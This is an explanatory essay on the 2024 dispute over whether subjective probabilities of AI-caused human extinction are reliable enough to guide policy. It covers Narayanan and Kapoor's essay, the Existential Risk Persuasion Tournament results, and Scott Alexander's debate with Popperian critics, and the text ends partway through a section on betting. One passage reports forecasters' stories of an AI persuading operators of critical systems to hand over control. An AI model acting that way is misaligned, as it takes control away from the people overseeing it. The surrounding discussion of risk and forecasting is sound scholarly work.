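# Replies to the 2024 argument that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy

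## The July 2024 essay and the exchange around it

Existential risk (x-risk) is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects. Some researchers, philosophers and forecasters believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, and many of them estimate its probability, such as a 10% chance of human extinction within a few decades. A person's estimate is often informally called their p(doom), which covers extinction and comparable disasters. By 2024 people were citing these estimates in debates about AI policy, including whether governments should restrict open releases of AI models.

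In late July 2024 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor objected to that practice in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that nobody has a method that supports these estimates well enough for a government to act on them. Their essay is mainly about extinction. Defenders of the estimates answered within weeks, and the exchange often mixed three questions: whether a probability for an unrepeatable event means anything, whether the published estimates are accurate, and whether governments may act on them.

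The question about meaning comes from an old division in the theory of probability, between frequentist and subjective probability. Frequentist probability is how often an outcome occurs over many repetitions. A fair die, for example, shows a six in about one throw out of six. Nobody can repeat the twenty-first century to count how often humanity goes extinct, so a 10% chance of extinction has to be a subjective probability, or credence. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects something, including an event that can happen only once.

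Unlike some critics, Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject credences for one-off events altogether. They say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended such probabilities. They describe their own objection as empirical, saying that current extinction estimates are unreliable and lack justification. They add that this could change in theory, but they don't expect it to. They also confine the claim to public policy. They argue that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, listeners would ask for evidence, and that a government that restricts what citizens may do owes those citizens evidence too.

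### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor say there are only three known ways a forecaster could justify an extinction estimate to someone who doubts it: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective estimation.

Induction needs a reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates the chance of a new one. A car insurer might start with all drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. There is never a single correct class. How much the choice matters depends on how closely the past cases resemble the new one. It hardly matters for a coin toss, and for car accidents different datasets might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek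 exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, yet a forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction from AI well beyond that point. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. They argue that none of these bears on the two main uncertainties: whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and whether people would lose control of it. They think past breakthroughs and disasters can still offer qualitative lessons, but can't be used to estimate a probability.

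The essay calls the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind", but it does not say how remote a class must be before it becomes useless. This is a weak point, because a defender of the estimates can accept the essay's whole spectrum, from coins to currencies, and place AI at a different point on it.

Deduction needs a model of the world that both sides trust. The essay's playful example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective gives a precise two-thirds chance of catching a thief. He can do so because he has worked out that the thief is methodically searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. The serious example is asteroid impact, which the authors treat as an exception among existential risks. The estimate there combines past data with physics, roughly as follows:

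1. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises.
2. Researchers extend that relationship to large impacts that nobody has ever observed.
3. Data from nuclear weapons tests, together with some assumptions from physics, indicate how large an impact would have to be to fill the skies with dust for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.
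4. The expected frequency of impacts above that size gives the risk.

Every step in the asteroid calculation concerns a physical system. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and governance, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear way to model either. Several studies model part of the problem by estimating when human-level AI might arrive. They assume that it will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both assumptions far weaker than anything in the asteroid calculation. Even if both assumptions were correct, they would only help estimate when powerful AI might appear, not whether it would escape control.

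That leaves subjective estimation, which the essay describes as guessing. It argues that a forecaster's judgement must still draw on past cases or some theory, since there is nothing else to draw on, and that calling the result subjective only spares the forecaster from explaining it. In effect, the forecaster asks to be trusted because of a track record.

Track records do matter in other fields, and forecasters have standard ways to measure them. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated person calls 20% likely, about 20% happen. Another is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event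 does not happen and 0.64 if it does, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores about −0.22 if the event does not happen and −1.61 if it does, and closer to zero is better.

Narayanan and Kapoor see several obstacles to using such scores for extinction. Skill may not transfer from one kind of forecast to another. A good record on elections, for example, would be no reason to believe someone who predicted an alien landing within the year. Extinction is also a tail risk, a harmful event of very low probability, and they calculate that a forecaster who overstated tail risks could go undetected through many millions of scored forecasts. Finally, long-range forecasts take decades to resolve, and nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction.

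### The tournament at the centre of the essay

Most of the essay's numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, held the tournament from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the most elaborate and best executed exercise of its kind.

The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. A superforecaster has a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments like those Tetlock ran, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. Only some of the experts worked on AI, while others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. FRI surveyed members of the public separately.

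Karger described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote down the reasons for their forecasts at every stage. Everyone answered the questions about existential risk and some of 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as AI spending.

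*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could not wait until 2100 to decide which forecasters to reward. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The reasoning is that if effort brings people closer to the truth, and if the best way to guess other people's careful answers is to think carefully too, then the best strategy is an honest, high-effort forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked elsewhere, for instance on the effects of Covid-19 policies. They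 doubt that either condition holds for AI extinction, because there is little evidence for effort to uncover and because participants in a later tournament could start from the medians FRI has now published.

The table gives the medians for 2100 as Karger reported them to Rodriguez and Harris. The last column is simple division.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
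| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | about 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about 0.004% | about 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | about 2 |

In the rows on AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in the row's subject. The figures for extinction from any cause are easy to mistake for the AI figures. Karger made this mistake later in the same interview, when he recalled the AI estimates as 6% and 1%.

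The medians for AI extinction match those in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor add the spread within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. Among superforecasters the upper quartile was only 1%, and the lower quartile was so close to zero that they could not distinguish it from zero on the graph. They conclude that the estimates of a relatively worried AI expert and a relatively relaxed superforecaster differ by a factor of at least 100, which is right if the superforecasters' lower quartile is 0.12% or less. Elsewhere they say that the two groups differ by an order of magnitude or more. That slightly exaggerates the gap between the 2100 medians, which is about eightfold for extinction and sixfold for catastrophe.

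The row on natural causes supports the essay's contrast between asteroids and AI. Past data give a reasonable base rate for natural causes, and experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same tiny estimate, so the experts do not inflate every rare danger. The row on nuclear war supports the contrast less well, because the gap there is nearly as wide as for AI, although nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Some of the disagreement over AI may therefore come from general views about how fragile the world is.

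Narayanan and Kapoor find the participants' written reasoning most telling. They report that participants had no quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. Instead, participants offered stories in which an AI persuades the operators of critical systems to hand over control, accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or looks for resources in space and leaves the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they deny that it makes a participant's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

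Karger's account to Rodriguez and Harris gives the discussions more structure, though he cautions that it passed through FRI's analysts. The two groups did not differ enormously on when advanced AI would arrive, with experts saying 2046 and superforecasters 2060. They disagreed about whether developers could align AI systems with human values, whether progress would continue at the same pace, and whether people would keep deploying risky systems. They also disagreed about the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, which experts put at 25% and superforecasters at 2% to 3%. These are identifiable disagreements about the world, and the essay's phrase "feelings dressed up as numbers" understates them. But the authors' complaint was the lack of a method for turning such answers into a probability of extinction, and the discussions don't supply one.

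Argument did little to narrow the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, also reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

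FRI then ran a smaller follow-up study with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed sharply. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, yet barely converged. FRI also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together, but the best single question it found was expected to close only about one of the 25 percentage points between them. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that forecasts mostly reflect people's prior beliefs.

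One result in the follow-up fits their reading less well. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population, the concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics apparently expected trouble too, but much later, so at least part of the large gap for 2100 is a disagreement about timing.

The essay also warns that different wording might have produced different numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) public survey supports this: when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower. A reader of FRI's announcement pointed out this result, which appears in the full report. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably weaker among experts, who mostly held considered views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to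 probabilities. That is plausible, but it was a personal judgement, not a finding, and it leaves open how much weaker the effect is. Karger concedes the general point when he says that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are not only unreliable but too high. Their first reason is that the people making them are self-selected. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can reasonably fear the change will be for the worse. They see a similar problem in forecasting, whose community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes existential risk seriously. People who are already worried about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

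The essay also discusses group pressure. It describes the AI safety community as somewhat insular and says that a high p(doom) can signal commitment there. Election forecasters with a shared bias would discover it after a few elections, but extinction forecasters get no such correction. Averaging many forecasts does not help if most lean the same way. The essay is particularly critical of surveys that poll large numbers of AI researchers, since those who respond may not be typical.

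Some of the evidence for selection bias is suggestive. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement picked out two relevant comparisons from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed to the end were clearly an unusual sample. But these figures cast more doubt on the experts' estimates than on those of the superforecasters, who had fairly weak ties to the movement and gave low estimates. Neither comparison shows that selection raised anyone's estimate, or by how much. The July 2024 essay describes the effect only as suspected or likely.

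They also acknowledge that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them aside because, in their view, the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI.

### What the authors accept

The essay's conclusion is narrower than its title might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work, and they think companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful. They ask forecasters who publish estimates to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the XPT for doing so. If policymakers give any of the estimates weight, they would rather it be the superforecasters' than the AI experts', because past research has found that trained forecasters outperform specialists.

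They also see a place in policy for forecasts of AI milestones, such as results on capability tests or effects on the economy. These events happen often enough for forecasters to build a meaningful track record, but choosing the right milestone is difficult. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 people had together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The authors agree with that forecast, because the question depends on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They do not think exam results reveal much about whether AI will replace workers, let alone whether it will kill anyone. They think forecasts of changes in the labour market or of military spending on AI would be more useful to a government, though harder to define.

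The essay is much more critical of p(doom) as a way to communicate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. The essay describes a cycle in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and officials turn the numbers back into vague fears. Yet it also describes Khan's 15% as about a thousand times higher than anything that would count as techno-optimism, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%. That comparison would be hard to make as clearly without a number.

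Narayanan and Kapoor reject government restrictions on AI development. They favour robust policies, meaning ones that do acceptably well across a wide range of risk estimates.

### Replies to the essay, and texts on the same argument

One of the earliest objections, in a reader's comment beneath the essay, contrasted AI forecasts with asteroid forecasts. An asteroid forecast can give the risk if nobody intervenes, and a government can then ask how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI risk has no such baseline, because there would be no AI without human action. A forecaster also cannot just imagine AI without any safety work, since companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. Two people who give different numbers may therefore be assuming different responses from companies and governments. The commenter thought that this made the probabilities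 useless for policy. A forecaster could reply by stating the assumed policy alongside the number, but the XPT's headline figures are given without one.

Few extended replies address the essay by name. The first was Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a 52-minute podcast episode of 5 August. Its host, Liron Shapira, went point by point through Kapoor's interview about the essay on another podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk. Shapira argues that Kapoor misunderstands the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the view that a rational person holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives.

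The other came on 20 August. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defended the use of probabilities for unique events, including in policy. Molly Hickman was then a product manager at Metaculus, and she also co-wrote the paper by Karger and colleagues. Neither she nor Shapira wrote as an academic philosopher.

Other texts often cited in this exchange are not replies to the essay. Scott Alexander's defence of non-frequentist probabilities came before it, and so did a podcast that disputed his post. Karger's interview came afterwards and covers the same tournament, but its subject is the research of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Narayanan and Kapoor thank Karger for comments on a draft of the essay. FRI's later *What did forecasters get right and wrong* returns to the tournament and reports no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about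 existential risk.

| Date | Text | Relation to the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Before late July 2024 | Scott Alexander's defence of non-frequentist probabilities | Same argument; the essay's authors cite it |
| Before late July 2024 | Podcast answer to Alexander | Same argument |
| Late July 2024 | Narayanan and Kapoor | The essay itself |
| 5 August 2024 | Doom Debates (Liron Shapira) | Reply by name |
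| 20 August 2024 | Hickman | Reply by name |
| 4 September 2024 | Rodriguez and Harris (interview with Ezra Karger) | Same subject |
| 2025 | Karger and colleagues | Same subject; journal version of the XPT results |

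## Can an event that happens only once have a probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a one-off event can have a probability, but many other critics of p(doom) do not. Scott Alexander answered those critics in early 2024, some months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He starts with their example. Anyone can check a 40% chance of drawing a white ball from an urn by drawing many balls, but nobody can run the same kind of check on a 45% chance that people will land on Mars before 2050. A forecaster who announced a 45.11782% chance would sound ridiculous, and the critics don't see why 45% is any better. Alexander gives five reasons for using such numbers anyway.

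His most persistent opponents are Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who trained in machine learning and host the podcast Increments. They answered the five arguments in an episode of 20 June, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (Chugg and Masrani, 2024). In November they debated Liron Shapira for about three hours in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). Both follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold explanations and then try hard to refute them. They accept Bayesian statistics when there is data to analyse, but object to putting probabilities on beliefs when there is none. They do not defend frequentism.

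### Percentages or words

Alexander first argues that percentages are clearer than words. Suppose experts conclude that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is very unlikely, but only Andromeda would require overturning known physics. A speaker who uses words to distinguish such cases needs many terms and has to hope that listeners rank them the same way. A percentage such as "about 5%" avoids this problem, and a space agency might well act differently at 5% than at 25%. Alexander answers the complaint that this is false precision by saying that people who often use probabilities tend to be well calibrated. He adds that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than to 20%.

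One Astral Codex Ten reader objected that people take the number of digits in a figure as a sign of its precision, and proposed that forecasters give only the digits they don't expect new evidence to change. Another replied that a person who bets on a rounded estimate will lose a little money on average, so the extra digits are useful even when they are bound to change.

In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, Masrani raises a different objection. He says he will gladly grade the strength of a belief from 1 to 10, as patients grade their pain for doctors, but he won't call the grade a probability. He thinks calling it one leads people to compare a feeling with something scientists have counted. His main example is *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by AI at 1 in 10. Ord lists these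 beside far smaller figures for asteroids and volcanoes, which are based on geological and astronomical records.

A ten-point scale would not work for extinction, however. The two XPT medians for AI, 3% and 0.38%, would both fall in the lowest grade, although the first is about eight times the second. Alexander's whole percentages are also too coarse, since 0.38% rounds to zero. A gap of 2.6 percentage points hardly matters around 50%, where it changes the odds by about a tenth, but near zero it can separate a serious danger from a remote one. Discussing tail risks therefore requires finer numbers than discussing elections, and there is less evidence to support them.

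Chugg and Masrani also quote the forecaster Michael Story on the British government's response to Covid-19. According to Story, Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, found that some of the most useful material he received was explanations of what was going on, rather than forecasts. A minister facing an outbreak wants to know how the virus spreads and what would slow it, and a percentage provides neither. This is a good reason to ask for explanations, but not to leave out the number. Hickman likewise treats forecasts as a complement to qualitative work.

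### The three coins

Alexander's second argument is that a probability does not state how much anyone knows, and doesn't need to. He describes three cases:

1. A coin is fair.
2. A coin is probably biased, but nobody knows towards which side.
3. An unknown process, perhaps a die, a roulette wheel or a presidential election, has results that someone has sorted into two groups and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails".

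The probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, although the person giving it knows a great deal about the first coin and almost nothing about the third process. Alexander concludes that 50% describes the balance between the outcomes. He points out that the same is true of ordinary words. He would answer "no" if someone asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of good studies support the first answer, while the second rests only on the lack of any reason to think monkey blood causes autism. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

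One of the main complaints in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* is that 50% is used to mean both that two outcomes are equally likely and that the speaker has no idea. Chugg and Masrani call this "insane". Alexander had complained that banning percentages would cripple people's ability to communicate, and they reply that his way of using percentages does that.

Both coins start with a 50% chance of heads, but a toss changes the estimate only for the second. Suppose the second coin lands heads either 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and both are equally plausible. The chance of heads on the first toss is then 50%. If that toss comes up heads, the chance that the coin favours heads rises to 80%, and the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). For the fair coin, it stays at 50%. Several Astral Codex Ten readers proposed describing ignorance by how far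 an estimate would move if its holder learned more. One reader would give 50% for a magician's trick coin, but would not expect to still say 50% five minutes later.

When someone must accept or refuse a single bet now, Alexander is right that only the 50% matters. But governments can often wait, or pay for research first. Suppose two estimates both put the chance of some disaster at 3%. In the first case, a year of research has a one-in-ten chance of raising the estimate to 30%, and will otherwise reduce it to zero. In the second, no feasible research would change the estimate. Both are honest estimates, but only the first is a reason to fund research, and it is a strong one. A listener can ask for this information, as Alexander suggests, but people seldom report it with the headline number.

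In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same probability can justify different policies, depending on how much confidence they deserve. Friedman and Zeckhauser judge confidence by the quality of the evidence, by how widely reasonable people differ, and by how much the estimate would respond to new information. Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence for AI extinction forecasts is poor and that reasonable people differ widely about them.

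### Samotsvety's 17%

The next argument appeals to results. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters that has won forecasting contests and made money on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Alexander imagines that it puts the chance of Joe Biden's impeachment at 17%, and he lists what makes 17% better than some other number:

- Events that the team calls 17% likely happen about 17% of the time.
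- Other good forecasters, experts and markets would independently arrive at something close to it.
- The number rises when news makes impeachment likelier, by an amount that most people find reasonable.
- An oil trader who relied on it would do better over the long run than one who picked numbers at random.

Alexander sees no point in denying that a number with all these properties is the chance of the event. If a critic still objects on metaphysical grounds, Alexander offers to call the number a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. He then gives a shmrobability of 66% for a Mars landing before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100.

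Chugg disputes how good such forecasters are. He cites a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, which found that the superforecasters' advantage over experts was closer to 10% than the often-claimed 30%, and was not statistically significant. He also notes that answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and that superforecasters typically score about 0.2. He takes this to mean that superforecasters are right only 60% to 65% of the time.

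That conversion is possible but pessimistic. A well-calibrated forecaster who is equally confident about every question and scores 0.2 is right about 72% of the time, because 0.72 × 0.28 is about 0.2. One who is certain about a fifth of the questions and gives 50% on the rest gets the same score but is right 60% of the time. You can't tell from the score alone where in that range a forecaster falls. This matters because Chugg said he would start to doubt his position if forecasters' accuracy kept rising and reached 70% or more. He also called successful betting the biggest challenge to Popper's followers.

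Shapira thought accuracy was the wrong test, since nobody can be highly accurate about questions that are close to a coin toss. He preferred calibration, and cited the prediction market Manifold, where events that traders gave a 70% chance happened about 68% of the time. Masrani accepted that people can make calibrated forecasts up to about a year ahead, but replied that calibration is easy when the questions are easy. He has a point, because a forecaster who says 30% every morning in a city where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Alexander's list is a stricter test than calibration alone, because it also requires that the probability change with news and improve decisions.

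Alexander's argument weakens after the list, when he moves from Samotsvety's 17% to his own 20% for AI. Nobody can check the first property, because there is no set of past human extinctions to check it against, and nothing corresponds to the oil trader's profits. The only property anyone can test now is whether careful people independently reach similar answers, and in the XPT they did not, even after months of discussion. The 20% may still be a sincere and meaningful statement of what Alexander expects, but it lacks the support that the 17% has. Whether forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions are also reliable about extinction is an empirical question.

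### Reasons and numbers

Alexander also answers a charge circulating on social media, which he doesn't attribute to anyone, that people use probability "as a substitute for reasoning". He replies that a probability is the result of reasoning, whether that reasoning took hundreds of hours or a moment. Even after only a moment's thought, he argues, giving a number is no worse than saying "I don't know, seems unlikely". He also argues that formal models can't replace informal judgement, because a forecaster with several models still has to decide how far to trust each one.

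Alexander applies this to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Some people object when others cite that figure in reply to an argument. Alexander compares citing it to telling a climate sceptic that climatologists believe in global warming. The sceptic learns that experts have arguments and find them convincing, although the statement is not itself an argument.

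The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Climatologists largely agree, and they publish models that others can inspect. The XPT's AI experts disagreed so widely that a person can cite one of them for almost any position. Bengio's number does lead a reader to his reasons, but his case then depends on those reasons.

Masrani had made a similar complaint in an earlier exchange of letters. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he quotes a passage where Ord starts from the expert community's view that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. Masrani imagines answering that he too is an expert, has read the literature and puts the chance at 0.00001%. A heckler then claims still greater expertise and a chance a thousand times higher than one half, which is impossible. Masrani argues that nobody learns anything from this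 kind of argument, because a speaker can defend any number this way.

*Epistemics (Part 10)*, on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises a more specific habit, which it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". A writer gives an implausible claim a small but significant probability, such as 1%, without substantial new evidence. If the claim would matter enormously if true, even 1% can decide the whole argument. This does happen, and Alexander's reply doesn't cover this abuse, since no reasoning produced the 1%. But the fault is the missing evidence, because someone who said "we can't rule it out" and drew the same conclusion would be making the same mistake without a number.

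Chugg accepts that people can reason about unique dangers. He imagines one analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war at 1 in 10 and another who puts it at 1 in 50. They would explain their estimates by discussing weapons, alliances and incentives, and one of them might change their mind. Chugg asks what anyone gains by attaching a new number at the end.

Shapira posed a puzzle in which a drunk friend at a party tosses an ordinary-looking coin ten times, gets an irregular mix of heads and tails, and then claims that the coin always produces exactly this sequence. Masrani said he would toss it again. Shapira said he was about 97% sure that the coin was ordinary. Chugg observed that Shapira had given some reasons and then a number, while he and Masrani would give just the reasons.

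The first ten tosses don't make a trick more likely, even though the friend's claim fits them perfectly and a fair coin had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing them. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and before the first toss nobody had any reason to suspect this one more than the others. If the chance of a trick coin that repeats some fixed sequence was 3%, the chance of one that repeats this particular sequence was 3% divided by 1,024. The two factors of 1,024 cancel, so the chance of a trick remains 3%. If the next ten tosses repeated the sequence exactly, it would rise to about 97%. Masrani is right to want to toss again, because the second ten tosses would be much more informative than the first. Extinction is harder for both sides because nobody can run the trial again.

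Masrani takes a deeper objection from Popper. A theory with more content is more useful to science because it gives experimenters more chances to refute it, but it is also less probable. "Today is Monday and it is raining" has more content than "today is Monday", and it can't be more likely. If scientists wanted high probabilities above all, they could limit themselves to statements that are true by definition. Popper's point is a good one about choosing theories, but a minister asking about a disaster is not choosing the boldest theory. And a good forecaster tries to give accurate probabilities, which are often low.

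Masrani proposes another way to make decisions, in which people think of possible actions, criticise each one as severely as they can, and choose the one that best survives. In an older post, Alexander had imagined a president who hears that an alien craft is about to land. The president has no statistical model, but would put the army on alert rather than the banana plantations. Alexander took this to imply a judgement about what the aliens were likely to do. Masrani says the president would reject alerting the plantations only because it would accomplish nothing.

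But "it would accomplish nothing" is already a judgement about what is likely to happen. Masrani's method does have the advantage of prompting people to invent new options. When a friend asked him whether to quit a job, he suggested part-time work or a leave of absence, neither of which appears in a calculation that compares only staying and leaving. The method helps less when two options survive criticism and time runs out. His advice then is to keep criticising, which a government with a budget deadline can't always do.

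### A lightly held number

In his last argument, Alexander responds to critics who say that people at least understand rockets and Congress, but know almost nothing about the future of AI. He agrees that AI probabilities deserve less confidence than those for Mars landings or impeachments, which in turn deserve less than a forecast of tomorrow's rain. He still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held view, because otherwise a knowledgeable person has to say "a little likely, but not super likely" and hope that listeners understand.

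Data offer little help in choosing the number. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that researchers can study how often terrorist attacks of different sizes occur and extend the trend to larger ones, but too few people have died because of AI to establish such a trend. Any trend drawn anyway would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, and it would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

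Masrani thinks this shows that the word "probability" covers two different things, and he suggests giving them separate names. When Shapira asked him whether humanity's chance of collapse in the next century was above one in a million, he replied that numbers were meaningless here. He was still willing to make comparisons, and put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse.

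Such comparisons can be turned into numbers. Suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, one of them black, and someone asks Masrani whether extinction from AI is more likely than drawing the black ball. If he says the draw is more likely, his credence in extinction is below 0.1%. Asking about an urn with a million balls would narrow the range further. He can refuse to answer at some point, which would show that his view is a range rather than an exact figure. But anyone who compares AI doom to the Mayan apocalypse has already implied that the range is low.

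### Does knowing nothing mean 50%?

Alexander goes further and says that a person with "zero knowledge" about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. Most people find this absurd, he thinks, because they do know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

Under the principle of indifference, a person who knows nothing about which possibility is more likely gives each an equal probability. The answer then depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. If the options are that AI destroys humanity or that it does not, each gets 1/2. If the options are that AI destroys humanity, does great harm that humanity survives, or does neither, destruction gets 1/3. A person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer one list to the other. Philosophers have known about this difficulty since the nineteenth century.

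Assigning 50% to every question doesn't work either. Someone equally ignorant about AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases would give each a 50% chance of being the cause of human extinction. Those chances add up to 150%, even though only one of the three can be the final cause. Dates produce a similar problem, because a 50% chance of extinction by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2100 leave no chance of extinction in the years between.

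Alexander's third coin avoids these problems because somebody has assigned the labels "heads" and "tails" arbitrarily, and the person answering doesn't know which is which. Knowing that the labels are interchangeable justifies an answer of 50%. Nobody has arbitrarily assigned the labels "AI destroys humanity" and "AI does not destroy humanity" in this way. A defender could imagine a person who gives a sentence in an unknown language a 50% chance of being true because its negation was just as likely to appear. That person could be consistent, but someone who understands the sentence no longer has the same reason to answer 50%.

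Shapira has a more ambitious answer to where a first estimate should come from. He relies on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that treats every hypothesis as a computer program that predicts observations. Shorter programs start with more weight, and evidence then shifts the weights. Shapira admits that no computer could fully carry this out. He compares it to a chess program that examines every possible game, which would play perfectly but take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Chugg answers that people can't be doing this in their heads, so it doesn't explain how they come up with ideas or numbers. The ideal also doesn't provide a figure for AI extinction, and it leaves some freedom in the starting weights because a program's length depends on the programming language used.

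Alexander's broader argument does not depend on the 50% claim, and he drops it almost immediately. He says people should weigh what they know, such as how rarely worlds end and how unusual AI is among technologies. He also concedes that nobody can get an exact starting figure by counting past technologies and treating AI as a typical one. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about reference classes.

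### What betting proves

The usual argument that credences should follow the rules of probability comes from the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in the 1920s, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The argument treats a person's credence in an event as the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not.

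Suppose someone would pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100, and 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells them both tickets for $1.05. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer loses 5 cents whatever happens. If the two prices added up to less than $1, the bookmaker would profit by buying both tickets from them instead. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a person can be offered a set of bets that guarantees a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book, if and only if their prices break the rules of probability.

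A bet can give even a forecast of extinction some practical meaning if the money is paid up front, since no one would be left to collect afterwards. Shapira proposed taking $1,000 from Chugg and Masrani now and paying back double, with interest, if the world still exists in 20 years. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that the world will have ended by then, so by his estimate the doubling makes up for the chance that he never repays them.

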